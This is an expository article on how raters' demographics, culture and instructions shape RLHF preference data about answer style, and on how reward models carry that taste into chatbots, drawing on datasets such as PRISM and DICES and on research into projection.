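# How raters' preferences over the style of AI answers vary by demographic group and culture

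## How taste in style enters preference data

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A model that does this well does not necessarily answer questions well, so developers then train it further using human judgment. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people picked. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the people who compare answers annotators, labelers, participants or raters, more or less interchangeably.

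Raters respond to an answer's style as well as its claims. Some prefer headings and bullet points, while others want two sentences. Raters therefore have some influence over how a chatbot writes to everyone else. It is less clear whether their taste in style depends on age, gender, education, country or language, or varies between individuals largely regardless of these categories.

### From one choice to a trained chatbot

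Two answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" might both say that exercise improves heart health, bone strength and mood. One is a short paragraph, and the other is a long bulleted list with a heading and a bold phrase at the start of each bullet. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a plainer version of this pair to illustrate a bias toward lists.

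The two answers differ in response style, meaning how an answer presents its content, apart from the content itself. Style has four parts:

- Length is the number of words an answer spends on a given set of claims. "Exercise reduces stress" is short; a full sentence about how people who exercise tend to find themselves less stressed is longer and adds nothing.
- Structure is how the answer orders and groups its points, for instance three numbered benefits where another answer has one flowing sentence.
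- Tone is the manner of address. "Great question! You'll feel amazing" and "Regular exercise improves mood" carry roughly the same news.
- Formatting is the visual markup, such as bold type, bullet symbols, headings and emojis.

The borders between these style categories are somewhat arbitrary. A paragraph that goes "first, second, third" has structure without formatting, but a bulleted list has both, and Bharadwaj and colleagues classify lists as structure. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting automatic scoring, classifies Markdown (the plain-text codes that produce headings, bullets and bold) as formatting. It also gives emojis and exclamation marks their own category and separates length from verbosity, which covers needless detail and repetition. These features also tend to occur together, and they are hard to separate even by deliberate rewriting. In Bharadwaj and colleagues'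 sample rewrite for length, the longer version of a one-sentence answer about exercise also adds new claims about thirty-minute sessions and cortisol.

A rater reads both answers and picks the list. This is a preference comparison, a judgment of which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. The dataset typically stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason. The rater may have found the list easier to scan, taken its length as a sign of effort, or been in a hurry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, warns that such labels are not ground truth in the way the answer to a mathematics problem is, because people make them under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture.

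Developers collect many comparisons of this kind and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is a second model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The standard way to fit one goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a rater chooses $A$ over $B$ is

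$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change them.

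The formula also converts an observed preference rate into a gap in scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. If the answers differed in no other way, the fitted gap would be about 0.64 in favor of the list. In real data, though, answers with lists may also be longer or better. The researchers therefore rewrote answers to make pairs that differed mainly in structure, and showed them to raters in the United States and the United Kingdom. These raters preferred the structured version about as strongly as the reward models did. This is better evidence of a taste for structure, but the instructions told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made lists count for more than they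 would in ordinary use.

In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the chatbot toward answers with higher scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes all the stages for InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt for some 33,000 prompts (ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons). The final stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. So a preference that raters showed on one set of prompts carries over to prompts for which no rater judged any answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if many of the chosen answers share a polite tone or a high level of detail, the reward model may reward those features even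 on prompts where they are irrelevant.

A small share of biased comparisons can make a reward model favor a style. For *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on comparisons from which they had removed every answer containing a list. On test pairs that were identical except that one answer used a list, this model scored the list version higher 51% of the time. When they mixed in comparisons in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Chatbots trained with reward models biased in this way wrote more lists and more bold text than before, and the effect was stronger when the chatbot kept generating new answers for scoring during training. The added comparisons were perfectly consistent, which real raters never are, and the models were small by current standards. Still, the experiment shows under controlled conditions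 that a style preference in the labels can affect a reward model's scores and, through them, a chatbot's answers.

Developers in 2026 still work this way, with variations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting fresh human ratings and comparisons at regular intervals and calibrating the reward model against them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe with no new human labels, in which the developers take an existing open reward model and subtract points for length. Whatever tastes shaped that reward model then pass into the new chatbot, and the length penalty adds the developers' own taste.

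### A score with no place for the rater

The formula above has terms for the prompt, the two answers and their scores, but none for the rater. If a retired teacher in Ohio and a student in Manila judge the same pair, both contribute to the same $r(x,A)$, and the fitting procedure treats any disagreement between them as random noise around one shared score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of rater effects among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, which it says are often violated in practice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person $i$ a separate score function $r_i$, instead of the usual single function for everybody, and tries to infer a new person's function from a few of that person's choices.

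Suppose one group of raters picks the exercise list over the paragraph 80% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time. The table shows the score gap the formula would give for three rater pools.

| Share of the first group in the pool | Share of choices for the list | Fitted score gap in favor of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |

Only the recruitment of raters changes between the rows, not anyone's taste, yet the reward for writing a list goes from substantial to nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score also reflects how the developers sampled the raters and fitted the model. The survey notes that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains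 the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Training can then turn a modest majority into near uniformity. Developers usually balance the score against a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution to this trade-off multiplies the starting odds of the list by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With the middle row's gap of 0.41 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 58, so a chatbot that began by writing lists half the time would write them about 98% of the time. Actual training runs do not reach the ideal solution exactly, but they shift the output in the same direction, and the 40% of choices that went to the paragraph have very little effect on it.

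All of this depends on groups having different preferences. If every group picked the list 60% of the time, recruiting more of one group wouldn't change the score. Ordinary preference data, which doesn't record who made each choice, can't show whether groups differ. If 60% of choices go to the list, each rater may pick lists 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always pick them while the rest never do, and the data would look the same either way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a formal version of this result: when raters differ and the data contain only pairwise choices, no finite dataset identifies the hidden types of rater. Finding out whether groups differ requires at least knowing which group each rater belongs to.

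### Who the raters were, and whom they had in mind

Early RLHF projects drew on small pools of raters. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their raters. The 21 who replied spanned a range of ages, nationalities and educational backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. The researchers argued that the pool should include members of the groups a model will affect. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom Ouyang and colleagues selected partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels. Any two of these contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data can't show where raters would have disagreed on them.

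Different tastes may explain some of the other 27%, but people also disagree because two answers are nearly equal or because someone misread the prompt. Even a real difference in taste may have nothing to do with demographics, since two women of the same age from the same town can disagree about bullet points.

Two datasets make it possible to look further because they include information about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings of chatbot answers to a survey profile of each of 1,500 participants. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) pairs judgments of the safety of chatbot conversations with each rater's gender, race or ethnicity, and age group.

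Even when we know who a rater was, we may not know what the rater was trying to do. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, though the contractors could not see where or how the answer would appear. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants which answer they preferred. Coyne's philosophical study of what developers use raters for, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), finds that developers rarely specify whose judgment a rater should supply. He argues that when instructions are vague, some raters will try to match the company's wishes and others will apply their own standards, so the reward model receives a mix of both. In the exercise example, the rater who picks the list may want a list (an own-need rating) or may think that a typical user would want one (an imagined-user rating), but the stored label is the same in either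 case.

Understanding raters' taste in style therefore requires evidence on two questions. The first is whether groups of raters, by age, gender, education, country or language, differ in how strongly length, structure, tone and formatting affect their choices. The second is whose needs raters have in mind when they mark one answer as better. The answers depend on each other. If older raters chose short answers more often than younger ones, they might like short answers themselves, or they might have pictured a different reader.

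## Rating for oneself and rating for an imagined user

The wording of the question partly determines whose needs raters have in mind. Some researchers ask raters which answer they would like to get themselves. Others describe a user or name a group and ask which answer those people would choose.

### Five ways of asking

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use stored facts about the person they are answering, had participants rate answers for themselves rather than for an imagined user. The 87 participants extracted recent questions from their own ChatGPT accounts and compared pairs of answers to those questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant, and the other didn't. The instruction was "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user."

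Style still affects ratings when people judge answers for their own needs. In a statistical model of 291 comparisons in which participants had a clear preference, extra headings and extra length carried the most weight, more than the relevance of the stored facts. A rater who perfectly follows the instruction to rate for themselves can still choose an answer for its headings, but the label then clearly reflects that rater's own taste.

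In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had six graduate students compare answers to programming problems on behalf of an invented user. The user was either a novice who values clarity and detailed explanations or an experienced developer who wants concise, technical answers. The researchers told the students to disregard correctness and judge which answer served that user better. They used these comparisons to check their automated version of "vibe-testing", which has language models as judges. Vibe-testing is the informal practice of trying out chatbots on one's own tasks and judging them by feel.

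Changing the persona can reverse which of two answers a judge prefers. The automated judges in the same study compared answers from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, with answers from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. On one set of programming problems, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons when the judges played a beginner and 91% when they played an advanced developer. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 often went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length like a tutor. These win rates don't measure what real beginners want, because the researchers wrote the personas' preferences and language models did the judging.

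In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), raters compared answers for real people they knew only from a profile. A language model wrote each profile by listing facts about the user from their past conversations with a chatbot, such as "user is a Java developer" or "user prefers bullet-points". Three raters then saw the profile, a question and two answers, one tailored to the profile and one generic. For each relevant fact, they marked on a five-point scale which answer they preferred given that fact. A rater could take this to mean "which answer would this person like?" or "which answer do I think is the better way to treat this person?", and someone who finds personal remarks from a chatbot creepy might answer the two differently.

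In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three raters read 150 pairs of answers. For each pair, they imagined asking ten people and estimated "how many would prefer answer A and how many would prefer answer B". A rater who prefers A can therefore report that only two of the ten would agree. The instruction doesn't describe the ten people, so one rater may imagine colleagues and another chatbot users in general, and their estimates could differ for that reason alone.

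The last method, vicarious annotation, specifies which group raters should imagine. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) defines it as asking each rater outside a group how a member of that group would answer a question about every item in a set. Researchers can then check these guesses against the answers that group members gave for themselves.

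### What developers have told their raters

Developers' own guidelines are harder to classify. In their instructions to the InstructGPT contractors, Ouyang and colleagues defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the user's task. They reminded contractors that "football" need not mean the American game, and they counted avoiding overly long or rambling answers as part of being helpful. Under these instructions, contractors rate for an imagined user, with some of the developers' own taste in length added. For borderline cases, however, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that contractors ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who is trying to help with the task, which is close to rating for oneself. Pairs of answers that differ mainly in style could easily be borderline, so contractors may have relied on their own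 taste most when style decided the outcome.

Other developers had raters write the prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's models and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. In Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), raters also wrote a prompt before choosing between answers to it. PRISM's participants also rated answers within conversations they had started.

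Raters who wrote the prompt themselves understand it better than contractors reading a stranger's request, but they may not need the answer. A crowdworker who asks for a cover letter only because the task requires a prompt will never send the letter, and may not mind that it runs to two pages. Such ratings fall somewhere between rating for oneself and rating for an imagined user.

### Projection

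Even if the instructions are perfectly clear and raters sincerely try to judge for someone else, they can still engage in projection, which means using their own taste to estimate what another user wants.

Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign, then asked them what percentage of other students would agree to do it. Those who agreed estimated about 62% on average, and those who refused estimated about 33%. Both groups were estimating the behavior of the same student body, so at least one of the averages had to be wrong. The false consensus effect is that people think their own view is more common than people with the opposite view think it is, though they don't necessarily believe that most others share it.

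*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposed that people estimate another person's reaction by starting from their own and adjusting in steps until the estimate seems plausible. In their experiments, participants took longer to say that another person would see something differently than to say the person would see it the same way. Time pressure made their estimates more self-centered, and payment for accuracy made them less so.

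For a rater comparing a bulleted list with a paragraph, the process would look roughly like this:

1. The rater reads both answers and finds the list easier to take in.
2. The rater assumes, as a first guess, that the user would find it easier too.
3. The rater thinks of reasons why this user might be different. Perhaps the question sounds like one from a person who wants a quick reply on a phone.
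4. The rater shifts the guess to allow for those reasons and stops once it seems reasonable, which is often too early.

We can write this as a formula. Let $T$ be how often the rater would choose the list for personal use, $U$ how often the user would choose it, and $a$ the fraction of the distance between them that the rater covers. The rater's belief about the user is then

$$B = T + a\,(U - T).$$

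With $a = 1$ the rater's belief about the user is correct, and with $a = 0$ the rater reports personal taste. Suppose a rater would choose the list 80% of the time, the user would choose it 50% of the time, and $a = 2/3$. The rater will then guess that the user would choose it 60% of the time. A second rater whose own rate is 50% would guess 50%, so the guesses differ by 10 points even though both raters tried to judge for the same user. In general, two raters who picture the same user and adjust by the same fraction will differ by $(1-a)$ times the difference in their own tastes. Asking raters to imagine a user may therefore shrink a difference between groups without removing it.

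Rating work seems likely to keep $a$ low, since answers are long, raters often work quickly, and they may know almost nothing about the user. Itzhak and colleagues interviewed their six students afterward. Several said they skimmed especially long answers and judged them by rules of thumb, and they found it hard to judge technical preferences they did not fully share or understand. This fits the account of adjustment that stops early, although the researchers did not test for projection.

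The students' agreement with one another also depended heavily on the task. On the original programming problems, pairs of students chose the same overall winner 94.4% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the problems to suit the persona, which made the prompts and answers longer, agreement fell to 40.0%. Agreement on which answer had the better tone and style for the persona fell from 97.8% to 23.3%. Itzhak and colleagues call the results on rewritten problems inconclusive, because there were only eight such items and the task was tiring. The high agreement on the original problems may be inflated, because the researchers had already screened out items on which the automated judges disagreed too much, and the persona descriptions stated which style the user liked. The students showed that they could apply a stated preference, which is easier than working out an unknown one.

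Projection can be reasonable. Robyn Dawes argued in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* (1989) that a person's own choice is legitimate evidence about other people. Suppose someone has no idea what share of people prefer lists and treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If they count their own preference as one observation, the rules of probability give an estimate of two thirds if they prefer lists and one third if they don't. The students' estimates about the advertising sign were close to these figures. The argument works only if the rater is a fair sample of the people in question. A crowdworker in the United States who judges answers for schoolchildren in Kenya comes from a different population, so the rater's own taste may be a poor guide.

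### Guessing what another group finds offensive

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) has the most extensive data on how well people guess one another's ratings, but it covers offensive speech rather than preferences over length, tone or formatting. Its 2,310 comments came from under the YouTube news videos of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. In a pilot, 66% of the raters were Democrats, so the main study reserved at least six of the twenty rater places per comment for each of three political groups. The final pool had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents.

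Raters said whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend people with the other political identities, which gave three sets of personal ratings and six sets of vicarious ones. One comment said that Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to find it offensive too, but Independents did not. This is consistent with Republicans projecting their own reaction onto Independents, though one comment can't establish a pattern.

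The groups' personal ratings already differed a good deal. Weerasooriya and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Democrats and Independents agreed most, with a kappa of 0.43.

Pandita and colleagues later analyzed the same data with other measures. One of them, cross-replication reliability, compares the individual ratings of two groups, again on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement. The middle column of the table shows how well a group's personal ratings match those of everyone outside it. The right-hand column shows how well the group's guesses match the personal ratings of the people they were guessing about.

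| Group doing the rating | Personal ratings against those of everyone else | Guesses against the target group's personal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.148 | Republicans 0.127, Independents 0.145 |
| Republicans | 0.154 | Democrats 0.140, Independents 0.171 |
| Independents | 0.178 | Democrats 0.183, Republicans 0.163 |

The guesses matched other people's views about as well as the raters' own opinions did, so asking raters to imagine another group seems to have added very little accuracy. This comparison is rough, because the middle column pools two outside groups and the right-hand column separates them. It also doesn't show why the guesses were poor. Raters might have stayed too close to their own views, as projection predicts, or moved far in the wrong direction because they held a false stereotype of their opponents. Finding out would require comparing each rater's guesses with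 that rater's own ratings.

Some evidence suggests that raters rely on stereotypes when they guess another group's preferences. Republicans agreed with one another more when guessing for another group than when rating for themselves, by every in-group measure that Pandita and colleagues used. Their reliability was 0.139 for personal ratings and 0.164 for guesses about Democrats. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to treat agreement among imagined-user ratings as proof of accuracy. Raters may agree because they share the same mistaken picture of the user.

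The two papers disagree about which group guesses worst. Weerasooriya and colleagues find that Republicans do, while Pandita and colleagues find Democrats the most isolated in their ability to predict others. Both analyzed the same ratings, so the ranking apparently depends on the choice of measure, and I wouldn't rely on it.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to style. Political opponents may have hostile ideas about each other that 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds don't have about each other's formatting preferences. But most people have heard a lot about what offends Republicans or Democrats, and very little about how either group likes its answers formatted.

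### Checking guesses about chatbot answers

To measure how well raters guess a user's taste in style, researchers would have to compare the guess with the user's actual choice. None of the studies above does this with human guesses. Itzhak and colleagues invented the personas in their rating study, so there were no real users to ask. Padmakumar and colleagues used their raters' estimates as the standard for testing a reward model and did not ask a crowd to judge the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues used profiles of real people, but those people took no part in the rating.

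The closest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which GPT-5.2 predicted which of two answers a participant would prefer. The researchers gave it the participant's question, the relevant stored facts and both answers. When participants had a clear preference, GPT-5.2 was right 58.1% of the time, barely better than the 55.0% from always picking the answer written without stored facts. A perfect score was unrealistic, because participants who repeated some of the comparisons three days later sometimes changed their choices. When the researchers combined its judgments over both orders of presentation, GPT-5.2 chose the tailored answer in 67.2% of cases, while participants chose it in 45.0%. It seems to have treated visible use of personal facts as a sign that the participant would be pleased.

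Human raters may not make that mistake. Zhang and colleagues asked raters which facts in a stranger's profile should affect the answer to a given question in any way, including its tone, vocabulary or level of detail. The raters picked about 20% of the facts, while language models picked 40% to 60%. The raters also judged 54.6% of the tailored answers to be no better than the generic ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants rated the tailored answer no better in 61.3% of cases when the chatbot was told to use stored facts where appropriate. The rates are fairly close, although the questions, chatbots and rating scales differed. Even identical rates wouldn't show that strangers can guess an individual's choices, because a rater can correctly estimate how often people like tailored answers without knowing which people like them.

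### One gap, several explanations

This matters for comparisons between groups. In an invented example, two groups of raters compare bulleted lists with paragraphs. The first group picks the list 70% of the time and the second picks it 50%, an observed gap of 20 points.

Suppose each label is a mixture of the rater's own taste $T$ and the rater's belief about the user $B$, with weight $w$ on the belief:

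$$L = (1-w)\,T + w\,B.$$

One can read $w$ as how much the imagined user influences each judgment, or as the share of judgments in which the rater thinks of the user at all. Both readings give the same average. Every row in the table below produces exactly the observed labels.

| Weight on belief, $w$ | Own taste for lists (first group, second group) | Belief about the user (first group, second group) | Labels (first group, second group) |
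|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80%, 50% | 60%, 50% | 70%, 50% |
| 0 | 70%, 50% | has no effect | 70%, 50% |
| 1 | has no effect | 70%, 50% | 70%, 50% |

In the top row, the groups differ by 30 points in their own tastes and by 10 points in their beliefs about the user, so weighting the two equally gives a gap of 20. The beliefs come from the projection example, where the first rater's estimate moved two thirds of the way from their own taste to that of a user who chooses lists half the time. In the middle row, raters consider only their own tastes, which differ by 20 points. In the bottom row, they consider only the user, so the two groups could have identical tastes.

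A developer who wants to write for people in the first group needs to know which row is true. Those people would choose lists 80% of the time if the top row is true and 70% if the middle row is, while the bottom row doesn't show what they would choose. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because a larger sample only measures the 20-point gap more precisely.

It would help to run an experiment in which the same raters judge the same pairs of answers under different instructions. The pairs should differ in style and as little else as possible, like the rewritten answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. In one round, raters choose the answer they would want to receive. In another, they choose for a described user. Everyone gets the same description, because otherwise the groups may picture different people. A third round uses the developer's ordinary wording. The rounds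 should come in random order and some days apart, so that raters don't repeat their earlier choices or exaggerate the contrast between themselves and the user.

If raters follow the instructions, the own-need round measures the gap in taste, $\Delta T$, and the imagined-user round measures the gap in belief, $\Delta B$. The ordinary wording gives the gap in labels, $\Delta L$. The weight follows from these. With the numbers in the top row,

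$$w = \frac{\Delta T - \Delta L}{\Delta T - \Delta B} = \frac{30-20}{30-10} = 0.5.$$

The formula fails when the gaps in taste and belief are equal, for instance when every rater projects completely. The two explanations then predict the same gap, so these ratings cannot be used to tell them apart.

The experiment should also have people who fit the description of the user rate the same pairs for their own needs. Researchers could then check whether raters' beliefs about the user are correct and calculate how far each group adjusts. In the example, the first group moves from 80% to 60% when the true figure is 50%, so it covers 20 of the 30 percentage points.

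If all judgments were independent, researchers would need about 200 per group under each instruction for an 80% chance of detecting that a gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, and about 3,100 to detect a change of 5 points. They should need fewer if the same people judge under each instruction, since each rater then serves as their own comparison. The offensive-speech study shows that this basic arrangement is feasible, since its 753 raters gave both personal and vicarious ratings of the same comments.

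### Which question to ask

The best argument for own-need ratings is that people know more about themselves than a rater can learn from a profile, including what they already understand, how much time they have and what they plan to do with the answer. Zhang and colleagues, who relied on third-party raters, write that ideally the user should judge a personalized answer. In their study, raters rejected or doubted 1,225 of the profile facts that a language model had extracted from conversations. In 53.9% of these cases the main problem was overgeneralization, such as concluding from a single translation request that a user was learning French. Someone who relied on that profile to judge for the user would favor answers suited to a language student, which the user might not be.

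This advantage depends on the rater having a real need. If a person who has never programmed compares two explanations of a database error and says which they would rather receive, the rating is sincere but not well informed, and reflects what a non-programmer likes to look at. Ratings based on real needs require people to bring their own questions, which takes more effort to organize and raises privacy problems. Different raters also then judge different questions. If older participants ask more about health and younger ones more about code, a difference in their taste for lists could come from the topics rather than from their ages.

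Asking raters to judge answers for an imagined user makes more sense when a product's users can't easily serve as raters, or when the deployment context (who the user is, what they are doing, and on what device or product the answer appears) differs from the rater's situation. A rater at a desktop computer may like headings and bold text, which are no use to someone hearing the answer through a smart speaker. Ratings based on that rater's own needs would favor the wrong style for the speaker, whereas a rater who knows about the speaker can allow for it. A company may also want a consistent style for a particular audience, such as nurses on a ward, and describing that audience to raters costs far less than recruiting nurses.

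Cost is also part of the reason for asking raters to estimate what a crowd would prefer. Padmakumar and colleagues state that asking how many people out of ten would choose an answer gives more reliable results than having each rater vote, though they cite no study for this. The claim is plausible for a small panel, because three votes can only produce a share of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, while three estimates can average, say, 43%. But the finer figure is no more accurate if all three raters have the same mistaken idea of what people like.

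Pandita and colleagues make a similar case for vicarious annotation. If one group can reliably guess another's ratings, developers can recruit fewer members of the second group and still represent its views. They suggest that Independents could guess the ratings of Democrats and Republicans. They also warn against relying on this method too much, because some offensive remarks target a small group in ways that most outsiders don't notice. Similarly, when rating style, a fluent English reader may not notice that an idiom or a long sentence makes an answer hard for someone still learning the language, and so may not adjust for it.

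## What the datasets record and how a group difference is estimated

PRISM and DICES both record their raters' demographics, though neither was designed to study style preferences. PRISM's participants chatted about subjects they chose and rated the answers they got, while DICES's raters judged conversations that other people had written.

### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues recruited their 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The participants were born in 75 countries. They included two samples of roughly 300 people each, designed to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States by age, gender and ethnicity.

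Before seeing any chatbot answers, participants filled in a survey about their age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, and how often they used chatbots. They also described their values in their own words and used sliders to rate how important it was that a chatbot be factual, creative, safe and so on.

Of the 1,500, 1,396 went on to talk to chatbots, and they held 8,011 conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial. Each conversation went like this:

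1. The participant writes an opening prompt, usually a single sentence.
2. Up to four models, drawn at random from a set of 21, answer it.
3. The participant rates each answer on a slider that runs from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stores the position as a number from 1 to 100 but doesn't display it, so that participants don't tie new ratings to old ones.
4. The model with the highest score continues the conversation. It gives two answers to each further message, and the participant rates those too.
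5. At the end, the participant uses more sliders to mark how well the top-rated opening answer did on seven qualities and how much each quality influenced the choice.

The seven qualities include being well written, factual, helpful and creative, but not length, structure or formatting. Participants could mention these in a written comment at the end of each conversation, and some did ("Shorter blocks would be nice"). Counting such comments by group would show who mentions length, but people may respond to an answer's length without mentioning it. Asking people in advance what they value doesn't solve this either, because Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey sliders and the sliders participants used after their conversations.

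PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so that they would apply their own standards. It also asked them, in a final comment box, what an ideal interaction "for you" would look like. Its scores are therefore closer than most preference data to ratings from people who need the answers themselves, even if some participants had no real need for them.

PRISM's instructions were in English, participants had to be fluent in the language, and 99% of the text is in English. Only 49 of the 1,500 participants described their English as intermediate or basic. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to compare English speakers from different countries, but not to find out whether people want a different style in Hindi or Portuguese.

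The answers were also short. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't dominate the ratings, and the answers averaged 89 words. A group's reaction to 60 words versus 120 may be a poor guide to its reaction to a full page with headings.

### DICES

For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues took 350 conversations from a collection in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They had 123 people in the United States each rate all of them, and removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters gave 36,400 overall ratings.

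The researchers aimed for equal numbers in twelve categories, formed by crossing three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. After the exclusions, 57 women and 47 men remained. The largest racial or ethnic group had 25 people and the smallest had 13.

A companion set has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, and each rater saw only some of the conversations. Aroyo and colleagues built this set to compare locations, and the smaller one to compare groups within a single country.

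DICES records judgments of safety, not style. Raters first said whether the conversation was in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. They then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and violations of safety policy. A single "yes" to any of these made the overall rating unsafe. Raters could not record that they found the chatbot long-winded, so a difference between groups in DICES is not evidence that they prefer different formatting.

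DICES is useful here because dozens of people from each of several groups judged the same material. Most annotation projects collect only three to five ratings per item, so one person may be the only representative of a whole age group.

### Choosing a prompt or sharing one

In PRISM, a difference in the topics groups ask about could be mistaken for a difference in taste. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that older people asked more about elections and travel, while women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues. They tested many associations between background and topic, using a threshold that about 1% would pass by chance, and 11% passed after they accounted for the type of conversation.

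PRISM also has only 40 cases in which two or more people rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt, and many of these were greetings. Eight people rated "Hello! How can I assist you today?", with scores ranging from 21 to 100. Across the 40 cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When a single participant received identical answers, their scores differed by only about 6 points, so imprecise use of the slider explains little of the disagreement. But some people may score more harshly than others, and 40 cases are far too few for comparing groups.

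DICES avoids both problems because everyone judged the same conversations, so topic can't explain a difference between two groups' ratings. But the raters hadn't asked the questions and had no use for the answers. A style study built this way would lose much of the advantage of ratings from people who needed the answers, and its results would apply most directly to the kinds of prompts the researchers picked.

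### Datasets that come close

A dataset made for studying how style preferences differ between groups would have several people judge the same answers, record who those people were, and either ask about style or vary it on purpose. Several datasets do some of this.

Politeness is part of tone, and two recent papers use politeness ratings linked to the raters' backgrounds. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) uses judgments of the same text linked to each rater's gender, age, race and education. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) uses ratings that also record occupation. In these data, people rated how polite a workplace email was. Two groups could agree about which email is politer and still disagree about whether they want a chatbot to write that way.

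*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people judge each scenario and recorded their demographics, but these people chose between courses of action. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings of overall quality for each of 15 answers to 50 open-ended prompts. Itzhak and colleagues asked directly about clarity, tone and style, but of only six students, who are too few to represent demographic groups. Each student judged twelve items, and only two items were judged by all six. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), had 3,603 people in five countries judge answers to prepared prompts before writing prompts of their own.

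None of these datasets was made to measure how groups differ in their taste for style, so researchers have to infer style preferences from ratings that people gave for other reasons. Researchers could make a dataset for this purpose by taking rewritten pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, showing each pair to as many people as rated each item in DICES, and giving those people PRISM's background survey.

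### Testing agreement by shuffling people

One way to look for group differences is to check whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this and applies it to DICES.

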